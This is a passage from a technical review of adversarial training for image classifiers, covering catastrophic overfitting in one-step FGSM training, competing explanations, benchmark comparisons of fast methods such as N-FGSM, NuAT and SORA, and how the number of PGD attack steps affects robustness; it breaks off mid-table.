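The loss may be less flat than a 7.5% change makes it sound, though. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which sets the target probability to 64% for the correct class and 4% for each of the other nine. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, it can't fall below 1.44, and a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.30. A 7.5% change in a loss of 1.8 would then be about a sixth of the range between those two values.

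Another reason the averaged weights are stable is that the last 100 batches make up only 5% of the average, so their behavior over longer periods is more informative. In 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the FastAT Benchmark, a comparison of fast training methods, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and not at all in seven. On CIFAR-100, they collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

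Finer measurements showed that the collapse is less abrupt than it looks. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. The network first lost robustness on images where its margin for the correct class was small, and the order was similar in a second training run. After the collapse, the network still had 86% accuracy against three-step PGD, a clear case of gradient masking.

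### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan used the averaged weights to recover from collapse. After each epoch, Pan measured PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images and, if it was more than eight points below its best value so far, replaced the current weights with the averaged ones. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse it was at least 9.6 points below.

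Pan added resets to a one-step method that uses a random start and two penalties on the difference between the network's scores for clean and attacked images. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, all four stayed robust and averaged 50.45%, about the same as the 50.49% for PGD training with weight averaging. The method took about half as long as PGD training.

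These results are weaker evidence for the reset than they appear, because it triggered in only one of the four runs. The other seed that had collapsed without resets now finished at 50.40%, even though the reset never triggered. Pan notes that adding extra measurements to a run can change which seeds collapse, so this seed may have avoided collapse by chance. The reset couldn't have caught the seed's original collapse, because accuracy on the held-out images had stayed high while test robustness disappeared.

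The run that did need resets gives stronger evidence. With the threshold at eight points, it finished at 50.61%. With the threshold at ten, training was identical until the first bad epoch, but the reset came one epoch later, after the collapse had already affected the averaged weights, and the run ended at 7.94%. A reset at epoch 18, just before the collapse, also worked and gave 49.99%, so the benefit comes from the averaged weights rather than the detector.

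On CIFAR-100, the method reached 27.15%, slightly above the 26.90% for PGD training with weight averaging. No reset was triggered there, so the gain must come from the rest of the method.

The reset also failed to fix plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.34%, about what the benchmark gets by keeping the best averaged checkpoint. Pan attributes this to a steady bias in the drift that also shifts the average. This is a problem for the theory because Pan measured the flat path in plain FGSM training. If the drift there has a steady direction, random variation can't be its main cause.

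### Easy features in the data

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. They distinguish features that help only on clean images from robust features, which still help under attack but are harder to learn. To control the balance between them, they added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, using a different pattern v(y) for each class y:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\,v(y)$$

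Each entry of v(y) is +1 or −1, and β sets the pattern's strength. At a budget of 6/255, FGSM training on the original images doesn't collapse. With the patterns added, the result depended on their strength:

- **β much smaller than ε.** The network ignored the patterns, and its robustness was about the same as on the original images.
- **β close to ε.** Training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.
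- **β much larger than ε.** The patterns alone were enough for robust classification.

When β is 8/255 and ε is 6/255, for example, an attacker can reduce the pattern from eight pixel levels to two. The pattern identifies the class perfectly on clean images but much less reliably under attack.

To find out what the networks relied on, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on images with the correct patterns, with no patterns and with patterns from other classes. PGD-trained networks used both the photograph and the pattern. FGSM-trained networks did too until they collapsed around epoch 8, after which they relied on the pattern alone, as ordinary networks do.

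Curvature rose steeply in both PGD and FGSM training. It levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it reached about 100 times the PGD value. The researchers infer that combining easy and robust features requires a more curved function. The curvature then makes FGSM ineffective, so training no longer pushes the network to be robust, and it goes back to relying on the easy feature.

A control experiment supports this. Everything that overlapped with the patterns was first removed from each photograph, so the network did not have to combine the two. None of the tested combinations of β and ε then caused a collapse, and curvature stayed low.

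The evidence from natural images is weaker. With FGSM training at 8/255, removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 47.0%, but at 16/255 it stayed at 0.0%. Fine detail therefore contributes to the collapse in some settings, but it can't be the only cause.

### The backdoor account

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that makes a network give a chosen answer when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. They propose that the changes FGSM makes to an input contain a trigger for each class, and that a collapsed network uses a separate pathway to get the label from that trigger. This is close to the original explanation of label leaking.

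They tried three remedies based on this idea, using CIFAR-10 at 16/255:

| Training | Final accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 0.00% |
| With a penalty on changes that resemble their class average | 21.00% |
| With an epoch of clean fine-tuning after a collapse | 21.75% |
| With a penalty on unusually large or small weights | 22.70% |

All three helped, although Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return after fine-tuning. The first penalty tests the trigger idea most directly, because it discourages patterns that images of the same class share. But it also acts on the input gradients, as GradAlign does, so its success also fits the curvature explanation.

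### Tests that separate the explanations

Each explanation makes a prediction that can be checked against the others' experiments:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Loss of local linearity | Keeping gradients aligned prevents the collapse |
| Undirected weight drift | The collapse doesn't depend on a particular conflict between features in the data |
| Easy features | Changing only the data can cause or prevent the collapse |
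| Class triggers | FGSM's changes carry a clear class pattern after the collapse, and a separate part of the network responds to it |

The evidence is weakest for the first half of the trigger account's prediction. Zhao and colleagues themselves found that FGSM's changes differed clearly between classes before the collapse and overlapped almost completely afterwards. They take this as a sign that a separate pathway dominates the gradient, but overlapping changes carry little class information for that pathway to use. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also saw the changes turn into noise after the collapse, even though the network then depended entirely on the class patterns in the images. Triggers may still raise accuracy under FGSM once a network has collapsed, but they seem unlikely to be the main cause.

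The evidence on a separate pathway is mixed. In the four-filter network, one filter caused most of the damage, and the penalty on unusual weights worked at 16/255. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find particular filters responsible in deeper networks. When Pan reset the most-changed parts of a collapsed network to their earlier values, accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse. The damage there seems to be spread through the network. Pan used plain FGSM at 8/255, so the failure could still be more concentrated at larger budgets.

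The control with non-overlapping patterns is the best test of whether undirected drift causes the collapse. It kept the one-step attack and the range of budgets but changed the data, and the collapse disappeared. Random drift alone doesn't explain that, but a conflict between features does. The flat training loss may still help explain why a network stays collapsed, because once FGSM stops finding harmful changes, the loss barely pushes the outer update toward restoring robustness.

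## Can a cheap attack train a model as well as a multi-step one?

On CIFAR-10, a one-step attack can train a model nearly as well as a multi-step one. At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the best one-step methods come within half a percentage point of PGD training in accuracy under AutoAttack, and they take about 40% of the training time. They reach this accuracy mainly by adding a penalty to the training loss, and multi-step training with a similar penalty is usually more accurate under attack. One-step methods are also less reliable, because settings that work on one dataset or network can fail completely on another.

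### One gradient, two uses

FGSM training uses separate backward passes for the attack and the weights, but a single pass can do both jobs. Computing the weight gradients already takes the calculation back to the first layer, and continuing to the input costs little more. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced, does the following for each batch:

1. Add the current change to the images and run one forward and one backward pass.
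2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Move the change one step along the sign of the input gradient from the same pass, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat m times on the same images, then carry the change over as the start for the next batch.

Teymourian and colleagues ran it with m = 8 for ten epochs, which takes as many passes as 40 epochs of FGSM training. The method saves computation, but each attack step uses a gradient from before the latest weight update, and the network trains on the same images eight times in a row.

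### Wider noise and remembered starts

N-FGSM keeps FGSM's single step of size ε, but it draws the starting noise from twice the usual range, −2ε to 2ε, and doesn't clip the total change to the budget. With a budget of eight levels, if the noise raises a pixel value by 12 levels and the step raises it by another eight, the pixel ends 20 levels above the original. Wong and colleagues' method would clip that change to eight levels.

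If the noise and the gradient signs are unrelated, N-FGSM's root-mean-square change to an input value is about 1.53ε, while plain FGSM never changes a value by more than ε. N-FGSM therefore can't succeed by making the changes smaller, and Teymourian and colleagues attribute its success to the changes varying in size.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes FGSM-PGI as a method that starts each attack from the change made to the same image in the previous epoch, instead of from a random change. Each epoch's single step can then build on the earlier ones, somewhat like a slow multi-step attack, except that the network's weights change between steps. FGSM-PGI also penalises differences between the network's predictions at the starting point and at the final attacked image.

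Storing a change for every image takes memory. The changes for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images fill about 0.6 GB at 32-bit precision. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many images and four times as many numbers in each, so its changes fill about 4.9 GB. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured peak memory use on Tiny-ImageNet of 18.57 GB for FGSM-PGI and 4.56 GB for N-FGSM. FGSM-UAP, a related method that shares a small set of changes among all images, needed 4.58 GB.

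### Penalties on scores and on curvature

NuAT trains on the clean images and uses the attacked ones only in a penalty. If each row of Z holds the network's scores for one image in the batch, its loss is

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\lVert Z_{\text{attacked}}-Z_{\text{clean}}\rVert_*$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along independent directions. Suppose a batch has two images and two classes. If the attack moves the first image's first score by 3 and the second image's second score by 4, the norm is 3 + 4 = 7. If both changes hit the first score, it is only √(3² + 4²) = 5. For the same total size, the penalty is therefore lower when the attack shifts all the images' scores in the same way. (Pan describes it as a penalty on concentration in a few directions, but the arithmetic goes the other way.)

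ELLE penalises curvature directly. It picks two random points within the budget, x_a and x_b, and a third point x_c on the line between them, a fraction α of the way from x_a to x_b. It then adds to the training loss

$$\lambda\,\big(L(x_c)-(1-\alpha)L(x_a)-\alpha L(x_b)\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero if the loss is a straight line between the two points. In the curved example from the first section, a change δ raises the loss by 4δ − 40δ². The loss is the same at δ = 0 and δ = 0.1 and is 0.1 higher at their midpoint, so the squared gap is 0.01. With ELLE's usual λ of 1,000, the penalty is 10. Unlike GradAlign, ELLE computes its penalty from loss values alone.

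### SORA and the size of the step

Teymourian and colleagues attacked collapsed networks with FGSM steps of different sizes. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with FGSM at 8/255, classified 91% of images correctly after a step of 5/255, but only 38% after 3/255 and 58% after 9/255. PGD at any of these sizes reduced its accuracy to almost zero. They call this epsilon overfitting. When every training step has the same length, the network can lower its loss near where the steps land and leave the rest of the perturbation budget unprotected. This network didn't fit the training step size exactly, since its accuracy was highest at a smaller step.

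Their remedy, SORA, varies the step and shortens it when the loss curves. It therefore needs a cheap measure of curvature, and they propose PertAlign:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x'+\delta,y)\big)$$

Here x′ is the image after its random start and δ is the attack step. Training computes the first gradient to find the attack. The weight update provides the second with almost no extra computation, as in Free training. Unlike GradAlign, which uses a random direction, PertAlign uses the direction of the attack, along which the loss tends to curve more.

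For a small step of size α in direction v, PertAlign falls below 1 by roughly

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\lVert h_{\perp}\rVert^2,\qquad h=\frac{Hv}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where g is the first gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. The vector h is the rate at which the gradient changes along the step, relative to its length, and only the part at right angles to g counts. A gradient that shrinks without turning therefore goes unnoticed. In the curved example, a step of 0.04 takes the slope from 4 down to 0.8, yet the cosine is still 1.

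SORA's step rule uses a ratio that does register the shrinking. Let p be the sign of g and g′ the gradient after the step. If the loss is quadratic, a step of size α along p raises it by α‖g‖₁ + ½α²pᵀHp. The two gradients reveal the unknown curvature term, because pᵀg′ = ‖g‖₁ + αpᵀHp. Solving for the step that reaches the peak gives

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

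In the example, r = 0.8/4 = 0.2 and α* = 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, which is exactly where the peak is. If r is 1 or more, the loss has no peak ahead and the rule uses the largest permitted step.

The working version is rougher. For each batch, SORA:

1. Adds a random start within the budget and computes the gradient.
2. Draws a separate step size between 0 and α* for every number in the image and moves by it in the direction of the gradient's sign.
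3. Clips to valid pixel values but, like N-FGSM, not to the budget.
4. Updates the weights and keeps the second gradient.
5. Mixes the new r into a running average with a weight of 5%, and sets α* for the next batch to 0.02/(1 − r) or 2ε, whichever is smaller.

The constant 0.02 replaces the actual step size in the formula, and every image in a batch shares an α* derived from earlier batches. At a budget of 8/255, α* is capped at 2ε whenever the average r is above about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at this cap for all but a few early batches. The CIFAR-10 results therefore test randomly varied steps and provide little evidence about the adaptive rule.

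Two medical datasets from the same paper are more informative. PathMNIST contains small colour images of colorectal tissue, and TissueMNIST contains grey images of kidney cells, with a budget of 3/255 instead of 8/255. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18, a common mid-sized network:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 43.95% | 1.90% | 48.15% |
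| ELLE | 40.63% | 34.60% | 42.67% |
| SORA | 43.83% | 35.54% | 47.06% |
| PGD-2 | 42.30% | 40.84% | 46.75% |
| PGD-10 | 46.15% | 50.70% | 48.56% |

On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive rule cut SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random draw of step sizes barely changed the accuracy (45.35%), so varying the step size alone doesn't explain SORA's success on this dataset.

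SORA's advantage over N-FGSM on PathMNIST depends partly on tuning. Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST to choose SORA's constants, and raising one of them from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered SORA's PGD-10 accuracy there to 19.90%. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, although the same change lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly nine points.

N-FGSM beats SORA on TissueMNIST, and on Tiny-ImageNet with a wide network it leads by 16.58% to 14.31%, so the paper's conclusion that SORA matches or beats other one-step methods everywhere is too strong. SORA often has the higher clean accuracy, though. On PathMNIST, two-step PGD beats every one-step method tested on all four convolutional networks, with only 1.5 times as many passes as FGSM.

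### Twenty methods under the same conditions

Published figures for cheap methods are hard to compare because each paper uses its own network, schedule and data. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase to remove these differences. On CIFAR-10 every method trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, image augmentation and label smoothing, and with no extra data. Each method gets three runs with different random seeds. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images and then tests it with stronger attacks. The table gives a selection, with the standard deviation across runs for AutoAttack:

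| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 |
| Free | 75.20% | 48.83% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 47.19% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 49 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 55.82% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 44 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 |
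| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 49 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 |

LIET is designed to keep information about the correct label out of the attack, on the theory that label leaking causes collapse. Pan and Yao helped develop it, so they may have been better at setting it up than at setting up some of its rivals.

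Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This holds for plain PGD, which NuAT beats by almost six points. But no one-step method in the benchmark matches weight-averaged PGD on CIFAR-10. NuAT comes closest, 0.39 points behind, and Pan's later method with resets reaches 50.45%, level with weight-averaged PGD.

The right PGD row to compare with the one-step methods depends on whether those methods also used averaged weights. According to the paper, every method did. If so, the two PGD rows should be the same, but they differ by more than six points.

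Judging by the memory figures, plain PGD is probably the only row without weight averaging, so the fair comparison for the one-step methods is with averaged PGD. Plain PGD training peaks at 1.30 GB and the averaged version at 1.39 GB, as one would expect if averaging stores extra copies of the weights. FGSM shouldn't need more memory than plain PGD, because both handle one pass at a time, yet it also peaks at 1.39 GB, and the other one-step methods use at least as much. The same pattern appears on the other two datasets.

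The accuracy in the plain row is also low compared with other researchers' results. A ResNet-18 that You and Lee trained with PGD for 100 epochs at the same budget had 48.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, and they don't mention using weight averaging.

The attack used for testing also affects this comparison. Under 50-step PGD, the one-step methods LIET and FGSM-PGI beat averaged PGD training by more than 1.5 points, but under AutoAttack they fall behind it. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have made one-step training look better.

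### Better attack or better loss?

N-FGSM changes only the attack, whereas NuAT and FGSM-PGI also add a penalty. Their results can help to show which change closes the gap. Three comparisons on CIFAR-10 give the following accuracies under AutoAttack. The first column is from Pan and Yao, the second from Teymourian and colleagues and the third from You and Lee. Training conditions differ between columns, so only figures in the same column are comparable:

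| Training | ResNet-18, averaged weights | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 44.34% | 42.23% | 41.38% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 43.95% | 45.17% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | not tested | 48.41% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 45.90% | 47.70% |
| PGD | 50.49% | 46.15% | 48.33% |
| TRADES | not tested | 46.50% | 50.16% |

N-FGSM is two to three points behind PGD in every comparison. NuAT and FGSM-PGI are never more than 0.7 points behind, and FGSM-PGI is slightly ahead in one. But plain PGD training doesn't penalise differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images. TRADES, which runs ten attack steps, does, and it beats all the one-step methods in both comparisons that include it.

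You and Lee offer a more direct test, because they add the same loss to many different attacks. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the network's scores f, and its second derivatives with respect to them form a matrix whose norm is at most ½. The loss on an attacked image can therefore never exceed

$$L(f(x))+\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)^{\top}\nabla_f L(f(x))+\tfrac14\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2^2$$

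The method trains on this quadratic bound instead of the loss under attack. The first term is the clean loss, the second estimates how much the attack raises it, and the third penalises any change in the scores. The gradient in the second term is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's probability, so it needs no extra backward pass.

Suppose the scores are 2 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and the attack changes both to 1. The clean loss is 0.13, the second term adds 0.24 and the third adds 0.5, so the bound is 0.87. The true loss on the attacked image is 0.69. The bound applies only to the change δ that the solver found, so a more harmful change within the budget can still produce a loss above it.

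Training on the bound throughout cost some clean accuracy, so You and Lee also tried shifting gradually from the bound to the ordinary attacked loss. Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack were:

| Attack | Ordinary loss | Bound throughout | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 43.34% | 38.48% | 39.31% |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% | 46.60% |
| FGSM-PGI | 48.41% | 48.35% | 48.58% |
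| PGD | 48.33% | 49.91% | 49.02% |

N-FGSM gains almost two points but takes about 20% longer to train. FGSM-PGI gains almost nothing, perhaps because it already has its own penalty. FGSM with a random start gets worse. You and Lee suggest that the bound smooths the loss around badly chosen attacks.

PGD also improves with the bound, so the gap between it and the one-step methods reappears. In four of the five settings, which included a wide network, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, PGD with the bound beat every one-step attack with it. The exception was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where N-FGSM scored 25.82% and PGD 25.40%. The results don't include variation across seeds, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Overall, a better loss seems to account for much of what the best one-step methods gain, and a better attack still adds some further improvement.

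### When one run in three fails

ELLE's three runs in the FastAT Benchmark varied so much (32.46 ± 25.27%) that their mean doesn't describe a typical run. If two of the runs were equally good, they would have scored about 47% and the third about 3%. By the same calculation, the third run would have scored 47% under PGD-10 and 37% under PGD-50. That would be severe gradient masking. It would also explain why the benchmark's checkpoint selection, which uses PGD-10 on held-out images, didn't help, because the failed network would have scored almost as well as the good ones.

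Selecting the checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy helps with the more obvious kind of collapse. FGSM without a random start still scores 37.28% in the benchmark because the selected checkpoint comes from before the collapse. The benchmark therefore measures each method at its best checkpoint, which is lenient towards unstable methods.

N-AAER, which is N-FGSM plus a penalty on attacks that lower the loss, is missing from the benchmark's Tiny-ImageNet results. Pan reports 8.74 ± 11.65% for it. Two runs at 17.0% and 0.5% would give about these figures, and random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%.

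The choice of network can matter as much as the seed. In Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, NuAT reached 45.90% accuracy under AutoAttack on a PreActResNet-18. On a ResNet-18, which differs mainly in the order of operations within each block, it averaged 18.60% with a standard deviation of 19 points, and on a wide network it reached only 7.13%. In experiments by You and Lee, NuAT reached 49.90% on a similar wide network, so it doesn't always fail on such networks, but its failures are hard to predict. N-FGSM stayed between 43.93% and 45.26% on all four convolutional networks that Teymourian and colleagues tested.

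They also trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, once with each method. Plain FGSM didn't collapse on CIFAR-10 and reached 21.91%, close to the 22.21% for two-step PGD. On PathMNIST it collapsed to 8.02%, compared with 43.09% for two-step PGD.

Three successful runs are weak evidence that a method reliably avoids collapse. If 63% of runs collapsed, three in a row would still succeed about one time in twenty. Even a method that fails half the time can take less time than PGD training, since two NuAT runs take 98 minutes in the benchmark, less than one PGD run. But someone has to notice the failed runs, and ELLE's figures suggest that testing with PGD-10 doesn't always reveal them.

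### More classes

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and larger images. Pan and Yao write that the ranking of methods is broadly the same on all three datasets. This holds for most of the leading methods under AutoAttack, but not for NuAT:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% |
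| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

NuAT drops from the best one-step method to one of the worst, probably because of the strength of its penalty. Teymourian and colleagues report that the usual strength, λ = 4, works for about ten classes but makes training collapse with many more. They lowered it to 1 and got 22.13% on CIFAR-100 with a PreActResNet-18, the best of their one-step results on that network and close to the 22.88% for PGD-10. Pan found the same sensitivity in a method that uses a nuclear-norm penalty. It scored 11.2% on CIFAR-100 at a strength of 4, and 27.15% when the strength was 1.25 and a second penalty was also adjusted. A one-step method loses much of its time advantage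 if it needs several trial runs to find the right strength.

On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET is 0.11 points ahead of averaged PGD, which is within the variation between seeds, and takes 40% of the time. Pan's method has a clearer lead, with 20.47% over three runs and no resets triggered. This lead is the best evidence that one-step training can beat a multi-step baseline that also averages its weights. But the baseline has no penalty on the scores, so the result doesn't show that the one-step attack is better.

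### Larger budgets

Some of the repairs fail at larger perturbation budgets. In Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, MultiGrad, which changes a pixel value only if gradients from three random starts agree on the direction, kept 36.65% accuracy under PGD-10 at 12/255 but 0.00% at 16/255. N-FGSM kept 37.54% and 29.23% at the same two budgets. SORA was slightly less robust than N-FGSM, at 37.32% and 27.12%, but had higher clean accuracy at 16/255 (67.66% against 61.20%).

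More surprisingly, You and Lee report that N-FGSM training beats PGD training at large perturbation budgets. Under AutoAttack, they measured 39.45% accuracy for N-FGSM and 34.81% for PGD at 12/255, and 34.97% and 24.48% at 16/255.

There are reasons to doubt this. In the same results, N-FGSM's accuracy at 8/255 is 48.98%, nearly four points higher than in their main comparison, while PGD's is almost unchanged. At 16/255, their N-FGSM accuracy under AutoAttack is also higher than what Teymourian and colleagues measured under PGD-10, a weaker attack.

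The PGD attack may have been too short as well. The paper by You and Lee gives its step size as 2/255 and says that only the budget changed. Ten such steps cover 20 pixel levels, but at a budget of 16/255 the allowed range is 32 levels wide. From a random start, more than a third of the pixel values couldn't reach the far edge, so N-FGSM may have beaten a multi-step attack that had too few steps.

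## Do more attack steps make a more robust model?

More attack steps make a model more robust up to about ten steps, and after that the gains are small. In one controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, going from four steps to ten raised robust accuracy by almost three percentage points. Going from ten to sixteen added half a point and took about one and a half times the computation. Training with attacks that stop soon after they succeed gives higher clean accuracy but less robustness under AutoAttack. Extra training images improve robustness far more than extra steps do.

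### What each extra step adds

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a wide 28-layer network against PGD with one to sixteen steps at the usual budget of 8/255. They tested it with APGD under two losses and with another attack that aims at the wrong classes in turn. On two published models, this test came within 0.1 points of AutoAttack. For K steps, their step size was

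$$\alpha=\max\left(\frac{1.25\,\varepsilon}{K},\ 0.007\right)$$

The lower limit of 0.007, about 1.8 pixel levels, applies from eight steps upwards. For the last column of the table, the training data also included 500,000 originally unlabelled images, labelled by an ordinary classifier.

| Steps | Step size in pixel levels | Passes per weight update | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
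|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 9 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 11 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 17 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

The low clean accuracy in the first row suggests that one-step training collapsed and that the saved checkpoint came from before the collapse.

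Without extra images, going from four to eight steps raised robust accuracy by 2.14 points, with 1.9 extra passes for each point gained. (The paper's text gives 2.59 points, which doesn't match its table.) Going from eight to ten steps added 0.75 points, at 2.7 extra passes per point, and going from ten to sixteen added 0.51 points, at 11.8 extra passes per point.

The last gain, from ten steps to sixteen, isn't much larger than the noise. The ten-step figure is the mean of ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. For the other rows, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that did better on held-out images. That choice raises the result by at most about 0.13 points on average, so the gain from sixteen steps may be nearer 0.4 after correcting for it. The gain is probably real, though, because it is almost the same in the runs with extra images, at 0.46 points.

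A small change in the test can affect measured robustness as much as extra attack steps in training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a lighter version of AutoAttack, with 40 steps instead of 100 and without FAB, and reports accuracies about 0.5 points above those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Comparing models trained with ten and sixteen attack steps is therefore useful only if both are evaluated with the same test.

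### Number of steps or distance travelled

The step-size rule also changes how far the attack can move. With one, two or four steps, it can move a pixel value by at most ten levels in total. The allowed range is sixteen levels wide, so from a random start, 37.5% of pixel values can't reach its far edge. This share falls to about 11% with eight steps and to zero with ten.

Some of the gain between four and ten steps may therefore come from the longer distance. Going from two steps to four, which left the distance unchanged, raised robust accuracy by only 0.16 points without extra images. But with extra images it raised accuracy by 1.56 points, so distance can't explain all the gains.

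Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, found that training with 10 to 40 attack steps of size ε/6 gave very similar robustness. Twelve steps of this size are enough to cross the allowed range from any starting point. Step size mattered more. With 20 steps, sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the best results.

By this reasoning, some researchers use more steps than they need. *Ignition Phase* (2025) trains with 20 steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255, enough to cross the allowed range two and a half times.

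### Measuring how close an attack is to a peak

The number of steps is a rough measure of an attack's strength, because the same number can bring one image to a peak of the loss and leave another far from it. Wang and colleagues proposed a measure for each image, the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the attacked image, and δ is the current change, then

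$$c(\delta)=\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(\delta'-\delta)\cdot g=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1-\delta\cdot g$$

FOSC is how much the loss could still rise if its slope stayed constant. The second form follows because, with a constant slope, the FGSM step is the allowed change that raises the loss most. FOSC is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every input value is already at the limit of its allowed range in the direction of its gradient.

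In the curved example from the first section, the loss rises by 4δ − 40δ², with a budget of 0.1. FOSC is then:

| Point | Slope | FOSC |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0, the clean image | 4 | 0.4 |
| δ = 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.048 |
| δ = 0.05, the peak | 0 | 0 |
| δ = 0.1, where FGSM lands | −4 | 0.8 |

FGSM ends at a point with twice the FOSC of the clean image, which correctly shows that the step went too far.

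On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD-10, Wang and colleagues sorted attacked test images into 20 groups by FOSC. Groups with lower FOSC had higher loss and lower accuracy, in a nearly linear relationship. FOSC also distinguished between training runs better than the loss did. When they varied the step size, the distributions of the training loss were almost the same, but the runs with the lowest FOSC produced the most robust networks.

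But a low FOSC doesn't guarantee a strong attack. FOSC is zero at any flat point, including x' = 0 in the ReLU example from the second section. It also shrinks when the gradients shrink, so a network with masked gradients can have a very low FOSC even when the attack has missed harmful changes to the input.

### Training from weak attacks to strong ones

Wang and colleagues found that FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. They concluded that strong attacks are easy to find early in training and that the network may overfit to them. Small gradients in a barely trained network could also produce low FOSC, so the measurement alone doesn't show that strong attacks are easy to find early.

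They tested the idea by replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. They then designed a schedule that strengthens the attack gradually:

1. At epoch t, set a threshold of 0.5 − 0.5t/100, or zero once t passes 100.
2. Start PGD from a random point in the budget.
3. After each step, compute FOSC for every image in the batch.
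4. Stop attacking the images whose FOSC is at or below the threshold, and continue with the others for up to ten steps.
5. Update the weights on the attacked images.

At epoch 50, for example, the attack on an image stops once FOSC reaches 0.25. During the last 20 epochs, the threshold is zero, so most images probably receive all ten steps.

The paper also bounds how far training with an approximate solver can end up from a stationary point of the worst-case loss. If FOSC is at most c for every attacked image, one part of the bound shrinks with longer training, but another part stays at

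$$\frac{2L^2c}{\mu}$$

L limits how quickly the weight gradient changes with the input, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards around its maximum. Halving FOSC halves this remaining error. The proof assumes that the loss has a single peak within the budget, but Mądry and colleagues found many peaks when they restarted the attack.

Wang and colleagues compared their schedule with the wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues and with an earlier curriculum that simply increases the number of steps during training:

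| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | 30-step PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
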